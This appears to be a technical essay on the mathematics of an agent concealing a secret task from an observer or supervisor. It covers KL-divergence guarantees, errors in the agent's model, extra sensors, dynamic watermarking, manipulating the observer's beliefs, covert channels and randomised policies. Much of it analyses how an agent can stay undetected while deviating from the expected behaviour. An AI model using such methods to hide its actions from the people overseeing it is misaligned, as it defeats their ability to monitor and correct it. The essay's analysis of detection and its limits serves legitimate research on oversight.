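Every figure for the four-state example depends on the 0.1 probability that β leads to s3, which the agent used to choose its 8:1 ratio of β to γ. The concealment guarantees assume that the agent computes its policy from the true transition probabilities P(s, a, q). These determine how often the agent's policy and the reference policy each produce a given path, and how often the agent reaches its target. An error in these probabilities can therefore make the agent both easier to detect and less likely to reach its target.

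The agent may have a poor estimate of some probability. It may believe that innocent agents occasionally do something that they in fact never do. Or it may have no estimate yet and have to get one by acting in front of the observer. In all the calculations below, the observer knows the true dynamics, say from long experience with innocent agents. (An observer with a wrong model of its own is a separate problem.)

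### A badly estimated probability

Let b be the true probability that β leads to s3. The agent believes that b is 0.1 and expects to reach s3 in 20% of episodes, at a cost of 0.0444 nats each. Its actual probability of reaching s3 is 8/9 × b + 1/9. If b is really 0.02, this comes to 0.129, and the divergence is

0.129 × ln(0.129/0.02) + 0.871 × ln(0.871/0.98) = 0.2401 − 0.1026 = 0.1375 nats.

The agent misses its target and is three times as conspicuous as it calculated. Over 100 episodes, the observer's lowest possible sum of error rates drops from 15.3% to 2.3%. If the agent had known the true value, it would have known that reaching s3 a fifth of the time requires at least 0.298 nats per episode, nearly seven times the figure it used.

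| True b | Mixing agent reaches s3 | KL(agent‖reference) per episode | Observer's lowest sum of errors, 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.271 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.112 | 0.424 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.111 | infinite | 0.31 |

For a fixed mixture, the divergence always falls as b rises. Overestimating how often innocent agents take the suspicious action is therefore dangerous, while underestimating it leaves the agent with more cover than it expected.

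Suppose the agent practises by playing β in 100 unobserved episodes and ends in s3 ten times. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.049 to 0.176. Over that range, the mixing agent's divergence falls from 0.078 to 0.026 nats, so a guarantee of 0.044 nats based on this much practice is only a rough guess.

The same holds wherever an agent relies on the randomness of its environment to conceal what it does. In an earlier version of the grid experiment, Karabag and colleagues describe an agent that goes down where the reference policy goes left, and that can attribute the move to the environment's randomness. If the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the others with probability 0.1, one deliberate wrong move adds 0.6 × ln 7 = 1.17 nats of KL divergence. If the agent actually moved in the intended direction 90% of the time, the same move would add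 2.86 nats.

### An event that never happens

If b is 0, an innocent agent never reaches s3, so a single visit proves that the agent has deviated. The divergence is infinite, but detection can still take time. The mixing agent reaches s3 in one episode out of nine, so the observer waits nine episodes on average for the proof and still lacks it after ten episodes with probability (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.31. The wait is almost the same in the last two rows of the table, although only one of the divergences is infinite. The difference is that when b is 0, the observer can accuse the agent without any risk of a false alarm.

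Karabag and colleagues give a simple check for this case. It removes every action that could cause a transition with probability zero under the reference policy, then tests whether any remaining policy still does the agent's job. If one does, the minimum divergence is finite. When b = 0, the check removes γ, and neither α nor β ever reaches s3, so the check correctly fails. But the agent runs the check on its own model, and if that model has b = 0.1, the check passes even though the true value is 0.

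A model can easily contain such an error, because a common way of estimating probabilities adds one imaginary observation of every outcome, so no estimate is zero. An agent that plays β 100 times and never reaches s3 would estimate b as 1/102. It would calculate a figure of 0.43 nats per episode for its job, which is high but finite, when the true figure may be infinite.

More data helps only slowly, because it takes about 30,000 innocent episodes without an event to conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.0001, and even that does not show that the probability is zero. In the stricter version of the grid experiment, innocent agents reach the red state with probability 0.0001, so an agent that watched 1,000 innocent runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no visit. If it then treated the red state as off limits, it would give up its secret task but keep its cover,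 whereas entering a state that it wrongly believed innocent agents sometimes reach would expose it.

### How errors add up along a path

The probability of a path is a product of one-step probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per step. By the chain rule for KL divergence, averaging this sum over the agent's paths gives the sum over states described earlier, in which the KL divergence at each state is multiplied by the expected number of visits.

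The same rule gives the distance between the paths the agent will really produce and those it predicts, with the agent's model of its own behaviour in place of the reference. If the model is off by 0.0001 nats at each step, the total over 1,000 steps is 0.1 nats. A per-step error of that size is about the same as taking a probability to be 0.100 when it is 0.104. By Pinsker's inequality, any detection probability the agent calculates could then be wrong by up to 22 percentage points.

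An error at a state that the agent keeps returning to can do more damage, because it affects both the expected number of visits and the nats added per visit. Suppose that in the four-state example, s1 and s2 send the agent back to s0, and the episode lasts until it reaches s3. The mixing agent then needs five attempts on average, for a total of 5 × 0.0444 = 0.22 nats. If b is 0.02, it needs an average of 7.8 attempts at 0.1375 nats each, or 1.07 nats. The total is nearly five times as high, although the amount per attempt only about triples.

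*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) reports a related effect in policies learned from samples. In a small test process with loops, with the number of samples per action held fixed, the learner's loss grew as the horizon (roughly, the length of an episode) to the power 3.07. Unrolling each loop into a chain of states that never repeat lowered the exponent to 2.06. A wrong estimate at a revisited state enters the calculation in the same direction each time, so it does not average out.

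A guarantee stated as a total variation distance can be corrected for a model error of known size. By the triangle inequality, the observer's lowest sum of errors is at least the figure the agent calculated minus the total variation errors in the agent's and the reference's path distributions. With b = 0.02 and one episode, this gives 0.90 − 0.07 − 0.08 = 0.75, while the true value is 0.89. But the correction can grow with the number of episodes, and by ten episodes the bound is uninformative. KL divergence has no such correction, because it can become infinite when b changes from an arbitrarily small positive value to zero.

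### A simulator in place of a model

Patil and colleagues' method does not need explicit transition probabilities. At each step, the agent simulates many paths from its current state under the reference policy. It weights each path by exp(−cost/λ), where the cost measures failure at the agent's own task and λ controls how closely the agent follows the reference policy. It then samples one path with probability proportional to its weight and takes that path's first action.

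Patil and colleagues prove that as the number of simulated paths goes to infinity, the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the policy that minimises expected cost plus λ times the divergence. The theorem therefore does not bound the divergence itself. They leave the analysis for a finite number of simulations to future work. With a single simulated path the agent just follows the reference, so at least in this extreme case, having too few simulations harms its task performance rather than its concealment.

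The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. All the randomness must then come from the reference policy, because the supervisor could prove any deviation from a deterministic one. The four-state example violates both conditions, since β has a random outcome and the reference policy always chooses it. Every simulated path would begin with β, and the agent would never choose anything else.

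Suppose instead that the reference plays γ one time in twenty and β otherwise, that the agent receives a penalty of 1 for missing s3, and that λ is 0.2. The optimal policy plays γ with probability 0.83, but the simulation method plays it with probability 0.33, even with unlimited simulations. The method overvalues β because it counts the one run in ten that happens to end in s3 as if the agent could choose that outcome. Liu describes the same bias as risk-seeking, and notes that learning the biased solution in a random environment can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon divided by λ.

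The simulator must correctly model the effect of each action and the reference policy. An error in the effects mainly harms the agent's task in this setting, because the supervisor sees actions as well as states. Patil and colleagues show that the transition probabilities then cancel out of the likelihood ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. With the reference that plays γ one time in twenty, the mixing agent's divergence is 0.030 nats per episode whatever the value of b, though in longer tasks b still affects how often the agent visits each state. A supervisor who sees actions also has more evidence than one who sees only states, who would measure 0.011 nats if b is 0.1.

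The paper tests the method on one simulated vehicle that tries to avoid areas under fire on its way to a goal. Only 4% of the reference policy's paths avoid these areas, and the vehicle does better when it puts less weight on staying close to the reference policy. At each of 50 steps, the vehicle simulates 100,000 paths with an exact simulator. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) presents the method again, still for deterministic dynamics and with convergence only in the limit.

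### Learning by acting

An agent with neither a model nor a simulator has to learn by trial. It can try β without raising suspicion, because innocent agents play β too, but it can learn about γ only by playing it in front of the observer. Twenty trials of γ in twenty successive episodes give the observer 20 × 2.30 = 46 nats of evidence. If the agent plays γ one time in nine, it needs about 180 episodes and the total falls to 8 nats. The sequential observer with a 1% false-alarm rate still flags such an agent after 104 to 119 episodes on average, when it has made only about a dozen of the twenty trials. A guarantee for the agent's final policy does not cover these learning episodes.

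Could the agent learn everything it needs from records of innocent behaviour? Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies this for an agent that maximises reward minus λ times the divergence, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let H be the horizon. If an event has probability p under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference is at least

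exp(−2.75 H/λ) × p^(1 + 6H/λ).

For H/λ = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the bound is 0.058, so an ordinary set of records contains many examples. For H/λ = 1, it is below one in a million. An agent that puts a high weight on looking innocent can learn from innocent records because its best policy stays close to them, but for an agent with a more demanding task, the records may contain almost nothing relevant.

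Rarely tried actions can also mislead the learner. In one of the paper's constructions, an innocent agent chooses a good main action half the time and otherwise one of many inferior actions, each of which appears about once in the data. Some of these succeed by chance on their only trial. A learner that uses the estimates uncorrected shifts at least half of its choices to such actions and loses a constant share of the achievable reward. Subtracting a penalty for scarce data prevents this. The theory also requires the reference to give every action a positive probability, so it does not apply to the supervisor who orders "always β", whose records contain no trial of γ.

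The agent can still have a guarantee if it can query a simulator that samples from the *true* random dynamics at any state and action. Both papers use the fact that a policy's shortfall in the weighted objective equals λ times the KL divergence between its distribution over paths and the optimal policy's. If the shortfall is ε, the divergence is ε/λ, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √(ε/(2λ)). With λ = 1 and ε = 0.02, this distance is at most 0.1, so the sum of the observer's error rates is at most 0.1 lower against the learned policy than against the optimal one.

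Liu proves that the number of samples needed is of the order of

K × H³ / (ε × max(ε, λ)),

where K is the number of state-action pairs, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. For a 20 by 20 grid with four moves per cell and a horizon of 40, this comes to about five billion samples, before constant and logarithmic factors. And the result is only relative. The agent knows that it is nearly as well hidden as the optimal policy, but finding out how well hidden *that* is requires the dynamics again.

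The evidence is weaker for agents that learn as they act. Karabag and colleagues mention earlier work on learning from demonstrations that uses sampling and gradient descent to minimise the same path divergence under unknown dynamics, but their convexity proof covers only known dynamics. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, study an agent that learns while a supervisor checks on it only intermittently, and support their results with hardware experiments.

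### Planning for the worst case

An agent that doubts its model can plan for the worst dynamics it considers possible. For example, the agent with 100 practice episodes has a 95% confidence interval for b of 0.049 to 0.176. To reach s3 with probability at least 0.2 for every b in that interval, it must play γ 15.9% of the time. Its divergence is then at most 0.143 nats per episode, provided b lies in the interval. If b is 0.1, the divergence is 0.085 nats, almost twice that of an agent with the correct model.

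Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025) develop a general method of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*. Their agent minimises expected cost plus KL divergence from a desired behaviour, under the worst dynamics within a given KL divergence of its learned model. They prove that uncertainty about the dynamics never helps the agent. They tested the method on small rovers with deliberately biased training data. The robust rovers always reached their goal, while rovers that planned as if the model were correct crashed into obstacles except when the direct route was clear.

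The paper studies control without an observer, and its result does not carry over directly to concealment. It fixes the desired behaviour and treats only the dynamics as uncertain. An agent that wants to pass as innocent is compared with a reference policy running on the *same* unknown dynamics, so the standard of comparison is uncertain too. In the four-state example, the set of dynamics within ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats of the model includes b = 0. If the agent allows for that much error, its worst case is infinite and it has no guarantee.

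Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, come closer because they place the uncertainty in the standard of comparison. This makes finding the worst case a non-convex problem. They give an algorithm for it and test the algorithm on a simulated pendulum. To keep the worst case finite, they admit only standards that give positive probability to everything the agent might produce. That rules out b = 0 but not b = 0.000001, and the divergence grows without limit as b approaches zero. Their convergence proof makes the stronger assumption that the true probabilities are never less than some fixed fraction of the modelled ones, which does prevent this unlimited growth.

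Other recent work on robustness concerns reward or reliability. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds on how many samples an agent needs to find a policy with nearly the best worst-case reward. *Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for robots to learn dynamics and rewards together while guarding against errors in what they have learned.

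The hard part of concealment is justifying a positive lower bound on how often innocent agents show the suspicious behavior. Ten visits to s3 in 100 episodes justify a lower bound of 0.049. Innocent agents reach the red state in the grid once in 10,000 episodes, so collecting ten visits would take about 100,000 episodes.

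## What the observer sees and what it expects

An agent can know its environment perfectly and still be wrong about its observer. Assuming "a fixed and known observer" means assuming that the agent knows which sensors the observer has, that the observer receives no other information, and that the observer expects exactly the reference policy the agent stays close to. An unlisted sensor or an extra source of information can only hurt the agent. Uncertainty about what innocent behaviour looks like helps the agent, but less than some published results suggest.

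### What an extra signal adds

Let X be everything that the guarantee allows the observer to see, and let Y be one more signal. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

KL of (X, Y) = KL of X + average KL of Y given X,

where the average runs over the agent's own distribution of X. The last term is never negative, so an extra signal never lowers the divergence. The data processing inequality makes the same point in reverse, since ignoring Y is a way of merging outcomes.

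The guarantee of Karabag and colleagues covers a supervisor who sees states but not actions. Suppose that the supervisor in the four-state example also sees actions. The reference policy never plays γ, so the first γ is proof. It arrives after nine episodes on average and carries no risk of a false alarm, whereas the sequential observer who sees only states needs 104 to 119 episodes. For a fixed number of episodes, the lowest possible sums of error rates are:

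| Episodes | Observer sees states | Observer sees states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0.000008 |

The second sensor raises KL(agent||reference) from 0.0444 nats to infinity. This hardly affects detection over a single episode, but over 100 episodes it determines whether the observer detects the agent. The agent cannot avoid this by choosing another policy, because the only policy with a finite divergence is always playing β, which reaches s3 too rarely.

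Even an imperfect action sensor speeds up detection. If the sensor reports "γ" in 80% of the episodes in which the agent plays γ and in 5% of those in which it doesn't, the divergence is 0.191 nats per episode, of which 0.044 comes from the states and 0.147 from the sensor. At a 1% false-alarm level, the average time to detection falls to between 24 and 40 episodes.

A signal can expose the agent even if it carries no information about the agent on its own. Suppose a gate opens at random in a tenth of the episodes, β leads to s3 exactly when the gate is open, and the supervisor logs the gate's state. The log has the same distribution whatever the agent does, so on its own it adds nothing to the divergence. But an innocent agent never reaches s3 when the gate is closed, while the mixing agent does so with probability 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1 per episode, so the supervisor has proof after ten episodes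 on average. This happens even though the agent's model of the dynamics correctly gives β a probability of 0.1 of leading to s3.

### A warden who knows almost everything

Engineers working on covert radio have tried to build side information into the guarantee. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) studies a transmitter that hides a weak signal under a public one, such as an ordinary broadcast. The warden knows the protocol, the timing, the pilot signals that receivers use for calibration, and whatever it can estimate about the channel. It lacks only the message and any secret key. It uses what it knows to estimate the public signal, subtracts the estimate, and tests what is left.

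Subtraction is never perfect. If the warden's receiver noise has variance σ_W² and the subtraction leaves an error with variance σ_e², then the residual has variance

σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e²

when nobody is transmitting covertly. The guarantee limits the divergence between the residual with and without the hidden signal to a budget δ, and it does so for every admissible state of the warden's knowledge, which is stricter than limiting the average. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the largest hidden message over n uses of the channel is then about

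σ₀² √(δn) / (σ_B² ln 2) bits,

where σ_B² is the noise variance at the intended receiver. The square root of n survives all of the warden's knowledge. Only the factor in front of it depends on how well the warden can subtract.

The numerical examples use σ_W² = σ_e² = 2 and σ_B² = 1. With a budget of 0.02 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality keeps the sum of the warden's error probabilities at 0.9 or more, a million channel uses carry about 816 hidden bits. A more cautious design, which also protects against a better-equipped warden, applies the budget to everything the warden has before the warden subtracts anything. By the data processing inequality, this is at least as strict. In the example, it halves the message to about 408 bits, the same size as for a warden that subtracts perfectly.

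The larger figure depends on the error σ_e² staying the same. If the warden later learns to subtract perfectly and the transmitter keeps its old power, the divergence rises by a factor of (σ₀²/σ_W²)² = 4, to 0.08 nats, and the guaranteed sum of error probabilities drops from 0.9 to 0.8. The paper calls σ_e² irreducible, but that depends on the warden's equipment, which the transmitter cannot inspect.

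The theorem also requires that the residual be Gaussian with a known variance and that the transmitter hide nothing in the design of the public signal. The warden has a great deal of side information, but only of kinds that the transmitter has listed in advance, and these don't include a log like the gate's.

### A secret signal added by the defender

Observers can also manufacture side information. The technique comes from the security of industrial control systems, where the standard example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, recount how it stayed hidden. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, and during the attack it played them to the control room in a loop while the centrifuges tore themselves apart. In the terms used here, the compromised sensor is the agent and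 honest reporting is the reference policy. A recording of honest data is statistically a perfect imitation of it. (The loop itself was a weakness, since real noise doesn't repeat exactly.)

The defence is to add a small random signal to the commands sent to the machine and tell nobody what it is. An honest sensor's readings will respond to it and a recording will not. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) sets this out for the simplest possible system,

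y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·u[t] + w[t],

where y is the quantity measured, u the command and w random noise. The command is the sum of what the control rule prescribes and the secret signal e[t], called the watermark.

In an example with b = 1, a noise variance of 1 and a watermark variance of 0.25, the control rule uses only the latest reading. The defender predicts each reported reading from the previous reading and the control rule, then subtracts the prediction. If the readings are genuine, e[t] + w[t] remains, and subtracting the watermark leaves noise with variance 1. If the readings are a replay, they contain the watermark from when they were recorded. Subtracting today's watermark then adds another 0.25 to the variance, which brings it to 1.5.

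The watermark raises the divergence between replayed and honest readings from zero to 0.138 nats per time step. At that rate, Wald's approximation gives detection after about 33 steps at a 1% false-alarm level. The gate's log works in the same way, since in both cases the observer has a record of randomness that the agent's behaviour should reflect.

Earlier researchers had used a secret signal against replay, a crude attack, but Satchidanandan and Kumar treat arbitrary false reports. They show that even if all sensors are malicious and collude, the distortion they can add without being detected has an average power of zero. The proof assumes a linear system with known parameters and Gaussian noise, honest actuators, and a secure communication network. The average is taken over an infinitely long record, so sensors that report falsely for an hour and then stop also add distortion with zero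 average power. The theorem therefore allows some damage, which is why *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) works with tests on finite records.

The watermark degrades performance because the machine receives the disturbed commands. In the example, it increases the variance of the disturbance by a quarter. A watermark with variance 0.01 would barely affect performance, but it would yield only 0.005 nats per step, so detection would take about 900 steps. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken the watermark of an industrial machine tool as it runs, based on the latest measurement and the detector's confidence that an attack is under way. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) does the same for controllers that rely on cameras. Both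 papers formulate the problem as a Markov decision process in which the defender makes the decisions.

An agent with a concealment guarantee cannot detect a watermark in anything it can check. Even if the supervisor with the gate truthfully announced the dynamics and the reference policy, the agent's calculation would still be wrong.

### Planning around imperfect sensors

Real sensors miss things, and an agent that knows what they miss can exploit it. The covert planning method of Ma and colleagues, which caps the probability of detection, assumes that the agent knows the probability of each possible reading from the observer's sensors, for every state and every action in that state.

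In their experiment, an agent crosses a 10 by 10 grid watched by three sensors with limited ranges. A sensor detects an agent within its range with probability 0.8, minus 0.05 for each cell of distance and a further 0.1 or 0.2 if the agent is on a cell that provides cover. The agent counts as detected when the log-likelihood ratio exceeds 3, which happens about 99% of the time if it ignores the sensors. With the cap set at 20%, the researchers found policies with detection probabilities of 17%, 9% and 9% at three levels of randomness in the agent's movements. These policies reduced the reward by between 7% and 17%.

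Each policy was then run at the other levels of randomness. In the least noisy environment, the two policies computed for noisier environments exceeded the cap on detection probability, reaching 29% and 33%. Every other combination stayed within the cap. The agent's model of the sensors was correct throughout, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a wrong one.

Suppose that in the four-state example the observer sees the agent only through a sensor at s3, which the agent believes detects 30% of visits. If the agent is right, the observer gets a report in 3% of an innocent agent's episodes and 6% of the mixing agent's, a divergence of 0.012 nats per episode. If the sensor actually detects 80% of visits, the divergence is 0.034, nearly three times as much. It can't exceed 0.0444 however good the sensor is, because a perfect sensor at s3 reports only what an observer of states would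 see anyway. An agent that computes its divergence against an observer of all states therefore won't underestimate it by misjudging how reliable the state sensors are. This bound doesn't cover sensors that detect something else, such as the action.

The cap on detection probability lacks even this property, because it depends on one fixed threshold. In the example with the unreliable action sensor, the supervisor might flag the agent after one episode if the log-likelihood ratio exceeds 0.5. Without the sensor, it flags every visit to s3 and so catches the mixing agent with probability 0.2. With the sensor, a visit to s3 gives a ratio of 2.93 if the sensor reports "γ" but 0.12 if it reports "β", and the probability of flagging the agent falls to 0.093. A policy that violates a 10% cap would therefore satisfy it once the supervisor had the sensor, even though the supervisor would then observe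 more.

The stronger observer has not become worse at its job, since its false-alarm rate has dropped from 10% to 0.5% and it has room to lower its threshold. But the result means that a detection cap proved for one set of sensors does not carry over to another set, even a poorer one, unless the threshold is recalculated.

### Guessing what the observer believes

Sometimes the agent cares more about how the observer will act on its beliefs than about being flagged. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, model this with a belief-induced reward, which depends on the observer's current belief as well as the agent's state and action. In their main example, robbers want to reach one of three banks, and the police know the three candidates but not which one is the target. For each time step the robbers spend at the target, they gain 10 if the police suspect another bank and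 lose 10 if the police suspect the right one.

If the next belief depends only on the current belief, the agent's state and its action, then the pair (state, belief) acts as the state of a larger Markov decision process, and standard methods can find the best policy. In the example, the police reconsider with probability 0.1 at each step. When they do, they choose at random among the banks that the robbers' last move brought closer.

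Robbers who go straight to their target and stay there eventually lose 10 per step. The best policy earns about 3.9 per step. Under it, the robbers stay at the target until the police realize it is the target, walk towards another bank until the police believe they are targeting that one, and then return. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that such an observer is easy to trick because it doesn't remember seeing the same routine before.

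These figures are for robbers who know the current belief, how it changes, and how it affects their reward. The paper then relaxes each of these assumptions. Robbers who know only that the police reconsider with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and who plan for the worst case, still earn about 3.5. Robbers who know only that the reward for success lies between 1 and 20 also earn about 3.5. Robbers who cannot observe the belief do noticeably worse, though still much better than those who go straight to the target. Robbers who are sure that the police reconsider with probability 0.1 can lose a great deal if the true probability differs from this by more than about 0.1.

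An agent that can't observe the observer's belief has to start from a prior, a probability for each thing the observer might initially believe. It then updates this prior using the observer's rule and maximises its expected reward. If the prior is wrong, the resulting policy may not be optimal against the actual observer. Suppose the robbers are outside their target and put the chance that the police have guessed right at 0.2. Going in for one step has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so they go in. If the chance is really 0.7, the expected reward is −4, and they should have stayed outside.

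In the example, the police drop their initial belief, and any error in it, only when they reconsider. The chance that they still hold it unchanged after t steps of a direct approach is 0.9ᵗ. This is 43% after eight steps, the time the robbers take to reach their target in the paper's sample run, and half a percent after 50. The simulations average the reward over 2,000 steps, so the starting belief has almost no effect on their results, but it may matter more than anything else to a robber who makes only one attempt.

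*Detection-averse optimal and receding-horizon control for Markov decision processes* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) relies on this kind of forgetting. The agent tries to keep the observer from assigning a high probability to its true location. The observer gets noisy readings of the agent's state, cannot see its actions, and does not know that it is hiding. The paper assumes that the agent knows the observer's belief, and justifies this by arguing that two observers with different priors who see the same data will eventually agree. They need not agree in the four-state example, where the agent stays permanently in whatever state it reaches. If the sensors can't tell s1 from s2, two observers who start with different odds on those states will keep those odds forever.

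The observer in the same paper updates its belief on the assumption that the agent behaves innocently. If a reading arrives that an innocent agent could never have caused, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, and the observer's belief is undefined. Li and colleagues write that this "may shock the adversary" into noticing that something is wrong, so they prohibit any action that could produce such a reading. The agent can follow this rule only if it knows what the observer considers impossible.

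### An observer unsure of the baseline

Every test discussed so far compares the agent with a known standard. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (2015) likewise defines covertness as a small divergence from the distribution that the warden expects when nobody is transmitting. The standard can be simple. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015), a warden who knows the strength of the background noise needs only an ordinary power meter to catch a transmitter that exceeds the square-root limit.

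Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) review the debate over what happens when the warden is unsure of the noise level in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*. Lee and colleagues had shown that if such a warden uses a power meter, the transmitter can covertly send a number of bits proportional to n instead of √n, because the warden can't tell added signal power from added noise.

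*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) objects to how that result measures covertness. The measure takes the warden's best threshold and assumes the noise level at which this threshold performs worst. This method comes from research on sharing radio frequencies, where it is cautious to assume the worst case because a device must reliably notice other users even under the worst conditions. For someone who wants to hide from a detector, the same assumption is the most optimistic one available.

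For example, suppose the true noise power lies between half and twice its nominal value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the warden receives the hidden signal at 1.4 times the nominal noise power. The signal is perfectly covert by the worst-case measure, because for any threshold there is some noise level at which the warden does no better than guessing. But a warden that sets its threshold at 1.9 times the nominal noise power makes a mistake only if the noise alone exceeds that threshold, so its error probabilities, averaged over the possible noise levels, sum to 0.037.

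He et al. propose using this average instead. To keep it at 0.9 or more in the same case, the received power must be at most 0.074 times the nominal noise, about a nineteenth of the earlier 1.4. If the intended receiver has the same signal strength and the nominal noise level, the rate falls from 0.63 to 0.05 bits per use of the channel. Keeping the average at 0.99 lowers the rate to 0.005. The permitted power does not shrink as n grows, so this is still an improvement on the square-root limit, but the power does fall to zero as the required covertness becomes perfect.

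Sobers and colleagues also describe a warden that learns. If the noise level stays the same over time, the warden can measure it when nobody is transmitting, even without knowing in advance when that will be. That restores the square-root limit. Their own paper adds a jammer, a second transmitter that emits noise at a power that changes randomly between time slots, so measurements from other slots don't help the warden estimate the current noise level. Although the warden knows the jammer's statistics and can use any detector, the original transmitter can stay hidden while keeping its power constant as the slots get longer.

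The same holds in the four-state example. Suppose that β leads to s3 with probability 0.1 at half of all sites and 0.2 at the other half, and that the supervisor doesn't know which kind of site it is watching. The mixing agent works at a 0.1 site and reaches s3 a fifth of the time, just as often as an innocent agent at a 0.2 site. On the worst-case view, it can never be detected. On the average view, a supervisor with a long record can flag every agent that reaches s3 a fifth of the time. It then catches every mixing agent and falsely accuses half of the innocent ones, so its error rates sum to 0.5, which is poor but well below the 1 expected from guessing.

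If the supervisor can also watch agents at the same site that it knows to be innocent, about 330 of their episodes are enough to identify the site with error rates that sum to 1%, and the agent loses its cover. The cover lasts longer if conditions change, for example if the probability is drawn afresh every month. The supervisor then learns nothing about the present month from past ones, as with the jammer. But an agent that reaches s3 a fifth of the time in *every* month will stand out, since an innocent agent would have ten such months in a row with probability 1/1024. The jammer result concerns a transmission in a single slot and doesn't show that the protection lasts any longer.

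*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) gives the most general account of when hiding can continue indefinitely, and its condition is geometric. The transmitter sends a certain "innocent" symbol whenever it has no message to send. It can communicate at a positive rate, meaning a number of bits proportional to n, if some mixture of its other symbols gives the warden exactly the same distribution of readings as the innocent one. Suppose the warden sees a 0 or a 1, and three symbols produce a 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the innocent symbol is the one with 0.2, an even mixture of the other two matches it exactly, but if it is the one with 0.1, no mixture can match it because both other symbols produce a 0 more often. The intended receiver must also be able to tell symbols apart to recover a message.

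If a warden doesn't know the state of the channel, its expectation of an innocent transmitter is an average over the possible states, which is easier to imitate than the expectation for any one state. Several of the earlier results that ZivariFard and colleagues group under this kind of uncertainty also assume that the transmitter and receiver share a secret key of unlimited length.

In the four-state example, mixing α and γ cannot imitate β, because β sometimes leads to s1 and sometimes to s2, while α always leads to the same one. But if the observer can't distinguish s1 from s2, playing α nine times in ten and γ one time in ten looks exactly like β, over any number of episodes. The agent still reaches s3 in only a tenth of its episodes, so this doesn't help if it has to reach s3 in a fifth of them. It can choose which episodes reach s3, which would be useful for sending signals or timing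 its visits, but the gate's log would remove that choice.

Perfect imitation of this kind often depends on the observer having a coarse sensor. ZivariFard and colleagues give the example of a warden that records only whether its reading, with noise of variance 1, exceeds a threshold of 1. If the transmitter sends −1.87 with probability 0.84 and 3.60 with probability 0.16, the warden's record has the same distribution as if the transmitter had sent nothing. A receiver with the same record can still decode the hidden message at a rate of 0.61 bits per channel use. A warden that kept the full readings could judge after one use whether the transmitter was sending, with false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities that sum to about 0.35.

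## An observer who does not know how the agent plans

An observer has sensors, a model of innocent behaviour, and some idea of how a concealed agent would act. Some concealment guarantees hold even when the observer fully knows the agent's planning method, while others hold only if the observer never suspects that there is one.

A bound on total variation distance still holds if the observer learns how the agent plans. It sets a minimum on the observer's error rates for every possible test, so an observer who steals the agent's planning software can choose a better test but cannot get below that minimum. For the mixing agent, the minimum after ten episodes is 0.64, even if the observer knows that the agent plays γ one time in nine. Bounds on KL divergence also hold against such an observer, because they imply bounds on total variation.

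A bound on the belief of one modelled observer covers only what someone who reasons by a certain formula will conclude from the agent's path, and it gives no protection against someone who reasons differently.

Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows how they work, a principle set out in 1883 by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers. Only the key has to be secret. Methods leak through captured equipment and former employees and are slow to replace, while a key can change every day. For an agent in a decision process, its own random draws serve as the key. The observer may know the ratio of 8:1 without knowing in which episodes the agent will play γ.

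A reader can sometimes tell from the error rate whether a paper's result holds for every observer or only for a particular one. If an agent has two equally likely goals, an observer who guesses at random is wrong half of the time, so no policy can push every observer's error above 50%. With five equally likely goals, the limit is 80%. An error rate above the limit can only describe a particular observer, probably one that would do better if it knew how the agent plans.

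### Two roads

Suppose a robot is going to one of two warehouses, which the observer considers equally likely. The robot can reach each warehouse by its direct road, which takes 4 units of effort, or by the other warehouse's road, which takes 6. The observer thinks that travellers prefer routes that take less effort but make mistakes, so it gives each route a probability proportional to exp(−effort/α), where α (not the action α) sets how much inefficiency it expects. With α = 1, it expects a traveller to take the direct road with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

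While the robot is on the road, the observer guesses its destination. An informed observer, who knows the robot's rule for choosing roads, also guesses the destination.

| Robot's rule | Modelled observer's average probability for the true goal | Informed observer guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always the direct road | 0.88 | 100% |
| Always the wrong road | 0.12 | 100% |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 50% |

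Always taking the wrong road fools the modelled observer best, but it hides nothing from an observer who knows how the agent plans, because that observer reverses the guess. Only choosing the road by coin toss works against both observers.

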